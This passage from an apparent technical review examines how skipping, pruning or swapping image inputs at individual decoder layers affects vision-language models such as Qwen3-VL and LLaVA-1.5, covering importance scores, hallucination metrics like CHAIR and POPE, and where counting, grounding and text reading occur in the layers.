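To estimate how much a layer matters, He and colleagues multiply everything it adds to the residual stream by a number g, which they call a virtual gate. The layer works normally at g = 1 and drops out at g = 0. Its importance is the average rise in the loss, the negative log-probability of the answer, when g goes from 1 to 0. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each layer, so they estimate it from the slope L′ and the curvature L″ of the loss at g = 1:

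L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½ L″(1)

They let the model write the calibration answers itself, which simplifies the formula. On answers drawn from its own probabilities, a model's expected loss is lowest when nothing has changed, so the average slope is zero. The average curvature then equals the average squared slope. Leaving out the factor of ½, which does not affect the ranking, gives

importance(l) = average of (∂L/∂g(l))²

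One forward and one backward pass per example yield this score for every layer at once.

Each layer has one gate for prefill and another for generation. He et al. computed the prefill and generation scores for Llama 3.1 8B on text and for Qwen3-VL-8B on instructions about images. In most layers of both models, the generation score was much higher. It also rose with depth and became extremely high in the final layers, while the prefill score fell towards zero.

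Part of that fall follows from the model's structure. No layer comes after the last one to use its updates to the prompt tokens, so its prefill score must be zero, as in ShortV. The scores also describe small changes to one layer at a time, while skipping a third of the layers changes many layers substantially at once. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence than the scores.

### How the deep layers use a prompt they did not process

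In Qwen3-VL-8B, the method works as follows:

1. All prompt tokens except the last go through layers 1 to 24 as usual.
2. Layers 25 to 36 leave these tokens unchanged. Each of these layers still computes keys and values from them with its own weights and stores the result.
3. The last prompt token goes through all 36 layers and produces the first token of the answer.
4. The answer tokens also go through all 36 layers, where they can attend to the stored keys and values.

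During generation, the deep layers therefore attend to the image tokens as they were after layer 24. ShortV also lets later layers attend to image tokens that have stopped changing, but in POP the question tokens stop changing too, so only the positions that produce the answer can get information from the image in layers 25 to 36.

The table compares this with ShortGPT, the method of Men and colleagues, which deletes layers for both stages.

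| Qwen3-VL-8B | Intact | Last third skipped in prefill only | A quarter deleted by ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (exam questions) | 51.33 | 50.67 | 32.22 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.67 | 69.28 | 53.07 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 82.24 | 80.73 | 33.69 |
| ScreenSpot (locating an element in a screenshot) | 87.03 | 86.40 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, text only) | 81.50 | 80.21 | 0.83 |

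This strongly supports part of the redundancy reading. With twelve layers skipped together while the prompt is read, none of them updates the image tokens or carries image information to the earlier words of the question, yet the model loses at most 1.5 points on four visual tests. One of these is a grounding test, which would be hard to pass with only coarse information about the picture. Gemma-3-12B lost 3.3 points on TextVQA and none on MMMU or RealWorldQA.

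The last column does not isolate the effect of the stage, because ShortGPT deletes a different number of layers and chooses them by Block Influence. He and colleagues do not report a test in which the same last third is missing from both stages. In their closest test, the last prompt token also skips those layers, which changes the path of only that token. The score on HotpotQA, which asks for short answers from several documents, fell from 63.13 to 11.45, while the score on GSM8K fell only from 80.21 to 77.33. A bad first token probably does more harm to a short answer than to a long solution.

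In another run, the skipped layers stored no keys or values for the prompt, so the answer tokens could not attend to the prompt tokens in those layers. Scores fell to 2.05 on GSM8K and 1.18 on HotpotQA. The deep layers evidently need access to the prompt, even though they do not need to update it. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because attention weight that normally goes to a few early tokens would have had to go elsewhere, as in the experiment by Fan and colleagues.

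He and colleagues also compared the pruned and intact models internally, on text prompts. In layers 25 to 36, the cosine similarity between the two models fell as low as 0.71 for hidden states and 0.46 for stored values. For the attention output during generation, it stayed above 0.96. They suggest that averaging over many tokens smooths out the differences. The answer tokens, which have gone through every layer, may also attend mostly to each other. In either case, the attention output at the answer positions hardly changed, which is more direct evidence than a benchmark score that the missing updates mattered little.

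Some tasks need more layers during prefill than others. With half the layers skipped in prefill, Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 78.54 on GSM8K but only 34.69 on HotpotQA. Skipping the first third of the layers instead of the last third reduced both scores to nearly zero. All these variations were tested on text tasks, so it is still unknown how many layers can be skipped for images.

### Why "layer 28 is redundant" is incomplete

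Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 20. Under POP, the first 999 prompt tokens skip layer 28 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The last prompt token and the first 19 answer tokens go through it, and the model stops after producing the twentieth. So about 98 per cent of the tokens the model processes skip layer 28, with little loss on the tests above. The generation scores suggest that the other 2 per cent need the deep layers, though He and colleagues did not remove layer 28 alone during generation.

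Whether a layer is redundant may depend on whether the model is reading the prompt or generating text, so a claim such as "layer 28 is redundant" is incomplete unless it specifies the stage. Shukor and Cord had tried the reverse arrangement on an older model, skipping half the layers for generated tokens only, and the caption score halved. A test that removes a layer from both stages at once may combine a harmless change with a very damaging one.

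### Whether generation needs these layers for the image

The deep layers could matter during generation because answer tokens take in information from the image there. They could also matter because they turn a nearly finished answer into a choice of the next word, which a model has to do with or without an image. POP cannot separate these explanations. Llama 3.1 receives no images and shows the same rise in generation scores with depth, so the rise in Qwen3-VL can be explained without the image.

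That does not rule out a visual role for the last third of Qwen3-VL's layers. Discarding image tokens in late layers hurt LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2 and made captions worse in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, which suggests that answer tokens in other models do use the image in those layers. It is not known whether the same is true of Qwen3-VL.

It would help to split each gate in two, with one gate on what an answer token collects from image tokens and another on everything else the layer adds. This is possible because attention adds up contributions from separate positions. If only the second gate mattered, the layer would not need to take information from the image tokens during generation, although it might still process image information that had reached the text earlier. Researchers could also compute the scores separately for words such as "green" or "bench" and for words such as "the",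 which depend much less on the picture.

### Counting invented objects in captions

The visual tests in *POP* mostly call for short answers, and none of them measures hallucination in free text. The usual measure for that is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

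CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

A program looks for 80 kinds of object from the COCO dataset. It turns plurals into singulars, uses a list of synonyms to count "player" as a person, and does not count "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as invented if it appears neither in the image's object labels nor in the captions people wrote for the image. Rohrbach and colleagues use both sources because people leave out many objects, while the labels miss some that people would reasonably name, such as a coffee table.

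In one of their examples, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone and wrote that she was "sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and it counts as one faulty caption in CHAIRs. It nevertheless scored 0.87 on the overlap metric CIDEr, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. Training a captioning model to maximise CIDEr raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised its CHAIRs from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. A pruned model that keeps its CIDEr score may therefore still mention more objects that aren't in the image than it did before pruning.

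CHAIR does not count wrong colours, numbers or positions, or any object outside the 80 kinds. It also depends heavily on caption length. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5 per cent chance of being invented, 23 per cent of captions with five objects contain an error, and 46 per cent of captions with twelve. *ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a CHAIRs of 26.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 when captions are capped at 64 tokens, and 55.0 per cent at 128. A layer removal that shortens captions could therefore appear to reduce hallucination, so CHAIR needs to be reported with caption length and recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

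POPE asks about one object at a time, which avoids the problem of length but can miss errors that occur in captions. When a model writes a caption, it chooses which objects to mention, and each word it writes influences the next. A model might correctly deny that there is a bench when asked, but mention one in a caption after writing that a woman is sitting in a park. Rohrbach and colleagues found that models that hallucinated more tended to make the kind of error that a language model would make from the preceding words alone.

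The two tests can also rank the same interventions differently. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied several methods for reducing hallucination to Qwen3-VL-8B. DAMO, which smooths the changes in hidden states between layers, raised the average F1 on POPE from 89.9 to 90.1 but also raised CHAIRs from 57.4 to 61.0 per cent. VCD, which contrasts the model's predictions with those for a distorted image, lowered POPE slightly to 89.7 and cut CHAIRs to 26.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length for this model, so shorter captions may explain some of VCD's reduction in CHAIRs.

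### Captions without one feed-forward network

Nobody appears to have published CHAIR scores for a vision-language model with whole decoder layers skipped or deleted, though an appendix could easily contain such a result that has gone unnoticed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) found that text-only models answered science and mathematics questions more accurately when they skipped certain deeper layers. The paper treats this as evidence that those layers cause hallucinations, but accuracy on such tests does not measure how much content a model invents. *AgilePruner* (2026) reports CHAIR scores, but after removing image tokens instead of layers. Keeping more tokens on the basis of attention reduced both hallucination and recall.

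Guo and colleagues come closest, because they removed half of a layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they switched off the feed-forward network of one layer at a time, kept its attention, and had the model describe 500 COCO photographs. The table shows results for some of the twelve layers they tested.

| Feed-forward network removed | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 14.8% | 80.6% | 101.2 |
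| Layer 10 | 49.4% | 14.8% | 80.2% | 91.9 |
| Layer 11 | 58.0% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 95.4 |
| Layer 16 | 60.0% | 17.7% | 81.1% | 103.5 |
| Layer 18 | 54.0% | 17.0% | 79.1% | 101.4 |
| Layer 20 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 78.7% | 98.6 |
| Layer 21 | 48.2% | 14.0% | 79.5% | 100.5 |

Removing layer 16's feed-forward network caused a net increase of 51 captions with an invented object, out of 500. This is unlikely to be chance, since the difference is about three standard errors even if the two sets of captions are treated as independent, and removing the network in any layer from 11 to 16 raised CHAIRs by at least 7 points. Caption length hardly changed, so longer captions do not explain the increase either. Liu, Wei and colleagues had found that removing one middle layer's feed-forward network usually did little harm on question-answering tests, though in other models. A part that looks dispensable on such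 tests may still affect how often a model invents objects.

The effect may differ between layers. Without layer 11's network, the model named more real objects and more invented ones, in slightly fewer words, so it may have become more likely to list objects in general. Without layer 16's network, recall rose by only half a point while errors rose by ten, which looks more like a loss of accuracy.

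Removing layer 20's network reduced the number of faulty captions by 16, and this became the method's main result on captions. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for harm in layer 16. The reduction is about one standard error by the same rough calculation, and recall also fell by about two points. The main result is identical to the best row in the comparison of layers, so Guo and colleagues seem to have chosen the layer using the same images they tested it on. In other models, the method lowered CHAIRs from 57.4 to 55.8 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, left it unchanged in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised it from 29.2 to 31.0 per cent in InternVL3-8B.

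Layer 18 looks different on POPE than on captioning. Weakening its feed-forward network by 80 per cent raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average POPE F1 from 85.97 to 86.22, while removing the network completely raised the share of faulty captions (CHAIRs) from 49.8 to 54.0 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because the first result comes from partial removal and the second from complete removal. Partial and complete removal can also have opposite effects on the same measure. Weakening layer 20's network by 10 per cent raised CHAIRs to 51.2 per cent, but removing it completely lowered CHAIRs to 46.6 per cent. If these small differences are real, a score based on tiny changes, such as a virtual gate, would predict the wrong direction for the effect of complete removal.

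Guo and colleagues' explanation for their results is that attention gathers visual evidence, while feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 introduce language priors that can override it. They measured how much each part shifted the model towards the right answer on 50 POPE questions. On the 40 questions the model got right, those feed-forward networks shifted it towards the right answer by 8.4 in total. On the ten it got wrong, they shifted it away by 3.5, while attention across all layers still shifted it slightly towards the right answer.

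This shows where the wrong answers gained support, but not that the support came from language alone. A feed-forward network also processes image information that attention has already brought to its position, so a misread image could produce the same numbers. The caption results also fit the explanation poorly. Guo and colleagues tested six layers in the supposed band on captions, and removing the feed-forward network increased hallucination for four of them and decreased it for two.

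### A side branch built from one layer

Wan and colleagues also intervene with a single layer, but they add a computation instead of removing one. At the chosen layer, they calculate attention a second time and switch off some of its heads. They keep the heads for which this ratio is at least average:

ratio = entropy of attention over text / entropy of attention over the image

Entropy is high when attention spreads over many tokens. The result skips the later layers, joins the state near the end of the model, and produces a second set of logits that is meant to be biased towards the text. The ordinary pass through the model is unchanged.

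At each word, Wan and colleagues compare the two sets of probabilities. If they differ enough, the method computes

final logits = 2 × ordinary logits − text-leaning logits

Suppose the ordinary logits are 2.0 for "bench" and 1.9 for "window", and the text-leaning ones are 3.0 and 1.5. The final logits are 1.0 and 2.3, so "window" now has the higher score. If the two sets nearly agree, the method instead adds three times the text-leaning logits to the ordinary ones.

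CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 55.0 to 49.8 per cent with captions of up to 128 tokens, and from 26.2 to 20.0 per cent with up to 64. InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL improved by 4 to 5 points at the 128-token limit. A signal from a single layer can therefore change how often a model invents objects.

Much of the gain may have little to do with the layer, however. Wan and colleagues sample each word according to its probability. When the two sets of logits agree, adding them roughly multiplies the ordinary logits by four, which would change the probabilities of two candidate words from 73 and 27 per cent to 98 and 2. The model then nearly always picks the most probable word. Without this addition, CHAIRs at 64 tokens was 23.5 per cent instead of 20.0, so the addition accounts for more than half of the improvement. Guo and colleagues measured 49.8 per cent for the intact LLaVA-1.5-7B when it always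 chose the most probable word. Wan and colleagues reached the same figure with their method, although the captions and images may not be comparable.

The choice of layer also made little difference on POPE, although the initial layer worked best of those that Wan and colleagues tried. Choosing heads by the entropy ratio was not essential either, since simply setting the attention to the image to zero in the side branch gave a CHAIRs of 21.2 per cent. These results do not identify a layer that causes hallucination. They also cannot show what the chosen layer does by default, because its normal output still passes through the rest of the model unchanged.

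## Replacing the image inside the model: visual functions located by swapping rather than removal

Researchers can also leave every layer in place and give one of them a different image. If the answer changes to match the new image, the model was using that layer's information about the image. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 decoder layers, numbered 0 to 27. Swapping the image at layer 18 alone made the model draw its bounding box around the object's new position in every trial. Removing the image tokens from a single layer instead often had an effect too subtle to interpret.

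### How a swap works

A swap replaces the keys and values that one layer has stored for the image tokens:

1. Run the model on two images that differ in one respect, such as the position of an object.
2. At the chosen layer, replace the stored image vectors of the first image with those of the second. Every other layer keeps the first image.
3. Let the model answer and record whether the answer changes.
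4. Repeat this for many pairs of images and for every layer. The share of changed answers is the layer's change rate.

| Function | Pair of images | What counts as a change | Where the rate peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A photograph containing an object, and a blank canvas | The model denies that the object is present | Layers 0 to 10, with some effect at almost every depth |
| Counting | Two artificial scenes with different numbers of an object | The number changes | Layer 12, at 87.4% |
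| Grounding | The same object in two places | The new box matches the swapped-in position | Layer 18, at 100% |
| Reading text | Two words on blank backgrounds | The transcribed text changes | Layer 22, at 92.8% |

Only the recognition and grounding tests check that the new answer matches the swapped-in image; the other two count any change in the answer. If one scene has five cubes and the other has eight, an answer of six counts as a change, although it matches neither image. Some of the changes behind the 87.4 and 92.8 per cent figures may therefore be errors. A useful control would be to swap in a scene with the same number of objects in a different arrangement, because any change in the count would then be an error.

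Shi and colleagues say the swap happens while the model generates its answer. If so, the words of the question have presumably already taken in information from the first image, and the test could miss a layer that matters only while they are doing so.

### Why a swap can find what removal misses

Unlike a deleted layer, a layer with a swapped image still runs with its own weights, and the model produced its image vectors from a real picture at that depth. The only unusual thing is that these vectors come from a different picture than those in the neighbouring layers.

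The green banana example shows why the two interventions can give different results. Suppose a swap replaces the green banana with a yellow one at layer A, so that the layer subtracts 2 from the margin for "green" instead of adding 2.

| Intervention | From A | From B | From the prior | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 | Green |
| A removed | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 | Green |
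| Image swapped at A | −2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | Yellow |

If the intact margin is m and a layer contributes c, removing the layer leaves m − c. Replacing its evidence with equally strong evidence for the other answer leaves m − 2c. The swap therefore changes the answer when c is more than half of m, while removal changes it only when c is more than m. This assumes that the other layers' contributions stay the same, but it could explain why emptying one layer had so little effect in Qwen2.5-VL.

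A changed answer doesn't show that one layer performs a visual function alone. Swapping the image at B would also produce "yellow", so A and B would both have a change rate of 100 per cent. Earlier layers also had to build the vectors, and later layers had to turn the information taken from them into an answer.

A change rate of zero also doesn't show that a layer has no visual role. If a third layer also added 2, the intact margin would be 5, and swapping any one layer would leave a margin of 1. All three layers would then have a change rate of zero, even though the answer depends on them. Shi and colleagues therefore need more evidence than low change rates to support their claim that layers away from the peaks contribute negligibly.

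Their claim that each function typically occupies only two or three layers also fits their counting results poorly. They put the peak at layer 12, but elsewhere give 14 to 16 as the counting layers. For a training experiment, they chose twelve layers with a non-zero change rate, 10 to 17 and 20 to 23.

That training experiment gives some independent support for where the swap located counting. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions by training small matrices added to selected layers. Counting accuracy rose from 68.0 to 72.6 per cent when they trained the twelve counting layers, and to 69.0 per cent when they trained the other layers with about as many added parameters. Training all the layers gave 70.9 per cent. The differences are modest, but they are in the direction we would expect if the swap had found layers that matter for counting.

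### Discarding the image from a given depth

Matched pairs of images are hard to construct for ordinary benchmarks, so for these Shi and colleagues discarded all image tokens from a chosen layer onward, which is a form of early exit. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CV-Bench questions cover counts, spatial relations, depth and distance.

| Layers without the image | POPE | MMMU | CV-Bench | TextVQA | ChartQA |
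|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Last 4 | 86.3 | 50.8 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Last 8 | 86.2 | 50.6 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| Last 12 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

The TextVQA score falls by almost 59 points when layers 20 to 23 lose the image as well as the last four layers. This agrees well with the swap results, where the peak for reading text was at layer 22. The CV-Bench score starts to fall when layers 16 to 19 lose the image, and drops to 44.2 when only the first ten layers have it. That is roughly consistent with the peaks for counting and grounding, although none of these benchmarks requires the model to produce a bounding box.

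The same results support the redundancy interpretation for object recognition. Without access to the image in its last eight layers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B can still tell whether a common object is present. When LLaVA-1.5-7B lost access to the image in the last 20 of its 32 layers, its POPE score fell only from 86.4 to 83.2. But its TextVQA score fell from 47.2 to 13.1, so it still needed access to the image in those layers to answer questions about text in images.

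Shi and colleagues also describe layers with visual functions as redundant for ScienceQA and MMMU, where models score about as well without them. This is fair for those benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about visual tasks in general because models can answer many MMMU questions without the picture.

### What a bounding box measures

Grounding tests usually score a box by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 30 pixels sideways, share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, which gives a score of 0.54. A shift of 40 pixels gives 0.43, which fails the usual threshold of 0.5. The model has to get both position and size right, so this is much stricter than a test of whether an object is present.

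A second method supports the swapping result on where grounding happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the text to an object's image tokens, four layers at a time. Box accuracy was most sensitive to blocking in layers 16 to 23, which include the swap's peak at layer 18. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, it was most sensitive in layers 16 to 19. Blocking attention and swapping have different weaknesses, so their agreement on Qwen2.5-VL is fairly good evidence that the model gets information for boxes at these depths.

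Answering a question about an object's position takes less precision than drawing a box around it. Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the image tokens covering one object with an average image vector. The model's success at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 per cent, but its accuracy on questions such as whether the object was left of another fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 per cent. Answering these questions also depended on several groups of early and middle layers. Shi and colleagues found that scores on relations and distances held up when many later layers lost the image, and suggest that the model relies on language priors for such questions. Given the dependence on earlier layers that Liu, Li and colleagues found, the model may instead have already taken the information from the image before those later layers. A run with no image at all would help to check this.

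Recognition requires even less spatial information. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, shuffled all the image tokens at the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder. The model's success rate at drawing boxes fell from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent, while its success rate at naming an object in the picture rose from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent. If removing a layer disrupted the model's information about position, a test of only which objects are present could miss the damage completely.

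### Box scores after pruning

Published scores for drawing boxes around objects are easier to find for models with image tokens removed than for models with layers removed. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) reports that pruning half the image tokens reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 56.1 to 15.3 per cent on RefCOCO, where the model must draw a box around a described object. The paper's correction brought accuracy back to 51.4 per cent.

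Much of the damage seems to come from the positions assigned to the remaining tokens. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares numbering these tokens continuously with a sparse numbering, which presumably keeps the gaps left by the discarded tokens. Switching a single layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B to the sparse numbering raised box accuracy sharply from the seventh layer onward, at first to more than five times the baseline, but the benefit nearly vanished after about layer 21. Position information therefore affects boxes across some fifteen layers of this model, far more than two or three.

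The choice of box measure matters too. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) removed some of LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B's image tokens in the vision encoder. On one part of RefCOCO, the share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 fell from 62.5 to 38.0 per cent, but accuracy on the centre of the box fell only from 94.6 to 90.2 per cent. The model could still find most objects but drew worse boxes. After further training, the share with enough overlap rose to 85.2 per cent, well above the intact model's 62.5. Removing the tokens can hardly explain such a large gain, so the training must have improved the model's ability to draw boxes. Retention after retraining can therefore be as misleading for grounding as for other tasks.

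I found no comparable RefCOCO result for a vision-language model with whole decoder layers deleted, though one may exist. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* includes grounding prompts among those it uses to rank layers, but none of its seven benchmarks scores predicted bounding boxes. The nearest result is the collapse of Qwen3-VL-8B's ScreenSpot score after ShortGPT deleted a quarter of its layers. The pruned model had also lost almost all its ability to solve written mathematics problems, so the collapse can't be attributed to lost grounding alone.

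### Vision by swapping, reasoning by skipping

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used swapping to locate visual functions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer skipping to locate reasoning. They swapped image tokens between pairs of images modelled on those of Shi and colleagues, and skipped one layer at a time while the model solved mathematics problems written as text. They divided the decoder into thirds and concluded that recognition depends mainly on the early layers, that counting, grounding and reading text draw on early to middle layers, and that reasoning depends mainly on late layers.

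This conflicts with the first swap experiment on one point. Shi and colleagues put the peak for reading text at layer 22, in the late third (layers 19 to 27). A difference in how the swaps were done may explain much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues changed the stored vectors at one layer only. Li and colleagues, according to their appendix, replaced the image tokens' hidden states at one layer and let the computation continue from there, so every later layer also worked with the second image.

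Suppose a model reads printed text only at layer 22. A swap confined to one layer would change the answer only at layer 22. A swap that carries forward would change it when started at any layer from 0 to 22, because layer 22 would receive the second image each time. A changed answer from this kind of swap therefore shows only that the model still uses image content from that depth onward. Treating the whole sensitive range as the location would wrongly place text reading mostly in early and middle layers.

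Skipping, by contrast, can exaggerate the role of late layers in reasoning. It removes everything a layer does, including its part in writing the answer, and late layers are especially important during generation. Li and colleagues list a limit of 128 tokens per answer for these experiments, which is short for a worked solution. If skipping a layer made the model's working longer, a correct solution might be cut off and counted as an error. The division between early vision and late reasoning may therefore partly result from using two different methods.

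Shrestha and colleagues found that arithmetic in the text-only Qwen 2.5 suffered most when they removed deeper layers, which agrees with the result for reasoning. But late layers could be necessary for mathematics and also read text from images, and the experiments on written problems cannot rule that out. A fairer comparison would skip each layer on the visual questions as well as the mathematical ones. Li and colleagues argue that swapping cannot locate reasoning because no particular tokens carry it. But swapping the numbers in a written problem would at least show where the model reads them.

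The study's training experiments give the division mixed support. Li and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and froze one third of the layers at a time. Their vision score counts only questions that the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black one, so it excludes most questions that can be answered without seeing the image.

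| Layers frozen during training | Vision | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 34 |
| Early third | 35 | 36 |
| Middle third | 25 | 38 |
| Late third | 30 | 34 |

The vision score was lowest with the middle third frozen, as their account predicts. However, freezing the late third left the reasoning score unchanged, although the paper describes a pronounced drop. They also copied only the early third of a model trained by reinforcement learning into the version from before that training, which raised that version's reasoning score from 60 to 79. All these scores are whole numbers, which suggests tests of about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The experiments show where training changes a model's abilities, which need not be where the original model does the same tasks.

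Li and colleagues call the division into thirds a coarse frame of reference and write that high sensitivity does not indicate "sufficiency or exclusive responsibility".

### Located layers and removed layers

The whole-layer deletions in the earlier sections used other models, so their results can't be compared like for like with these swap results. The direct test would be to delete layer 18 from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ask the model for bounding boxes, then delete layer 22 and ask it to read.

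In Qwen3-VL-8B, Madinei and colleagues found the highest cosine similarities around layers 15 to 25 of 36 (about 42 to 69 per cent of the way through the decoder). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counting peaks at about 43 per cent of the way through, grounding at about 64 per cent and reading text at 79 per cent. Choosing which layers to delete by similarity might therefore remove layers at depths where Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts and locates objects. This is only a reason to run the test, because the models differ in design and a function may not be at the same relative depth in both.

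LLaVA-1.5-13B allows a closer comparison, though ShortV freezes image tokens instead of deleting layers. Its list of frozen layers for this model includes all those from 20 to 39. When Shi and colleagues discarded the image tokens from the last eight layers, the model's TextVQA score fell from 48.7 to 44.8. When they discarded the tokens from the last sixteen, it fell to 16.6. Layers 24 to 31 are thus important for reading text in images, yet all of them are on ShortV's list. The results are compatible because the text can still attend to frozen image tokens, but the list clearly includes layers with a visual role.

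### Differences between model families

Shi and colleagues report the same order of functions in several models: recognition, counting, grounding, then reading text. This doesn't mean that each function occurs at the same depth in every model. Their token-dropping results broadly support the order for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. As image tokens are dropped from more of the later layers, reading text fails first, then spatial questions, then recognition.

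Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, used attention weights to look for grounding layers. On 100 images, each with a box marking the evidence for the answer, they measured how well each layer's attention separated image tokens inside the box from those outside. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. In the 2- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, the scores peaked in layers 0 to 5, at about 0.75 to 0.77. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, which has 40 decoder layers, they peaked in layers 15 to 20. Both ranges are six layers wide because Raghu and Pandev chose a block of that size around the peak.

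A likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into several layers of the decoder, while GLM adds the image only at the input. Attention is weaker evidence than a swap because a layer may attend to the right part of the image without changing the answer, and attention weights do not show what information the layer takes from it. Averaging over attention heads can also hide a single head that matters. Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that their measurements are correlational and propose interventions as the next step.

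Intervention experiments also show differences between model families. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the attention heads with the largest causal effect on boxes and object names are in early to middle layers in LLaVA-1.5, but in middle to late layers in InternVL-3.5. The InternVL model they studied contains the language model Qwen3-8B, so it would be surprising if grounding in Qwen3-VL-8B finished by layer 5. Qwen3-VL-8B's extra visual inputs might move grounding earlier, or its early layers might attend to the right region while the answer depends mostly on the information that later layers take from the image. Swapping the image one layer at a time in Qwen3-VL-8B would help decide between these explanations.
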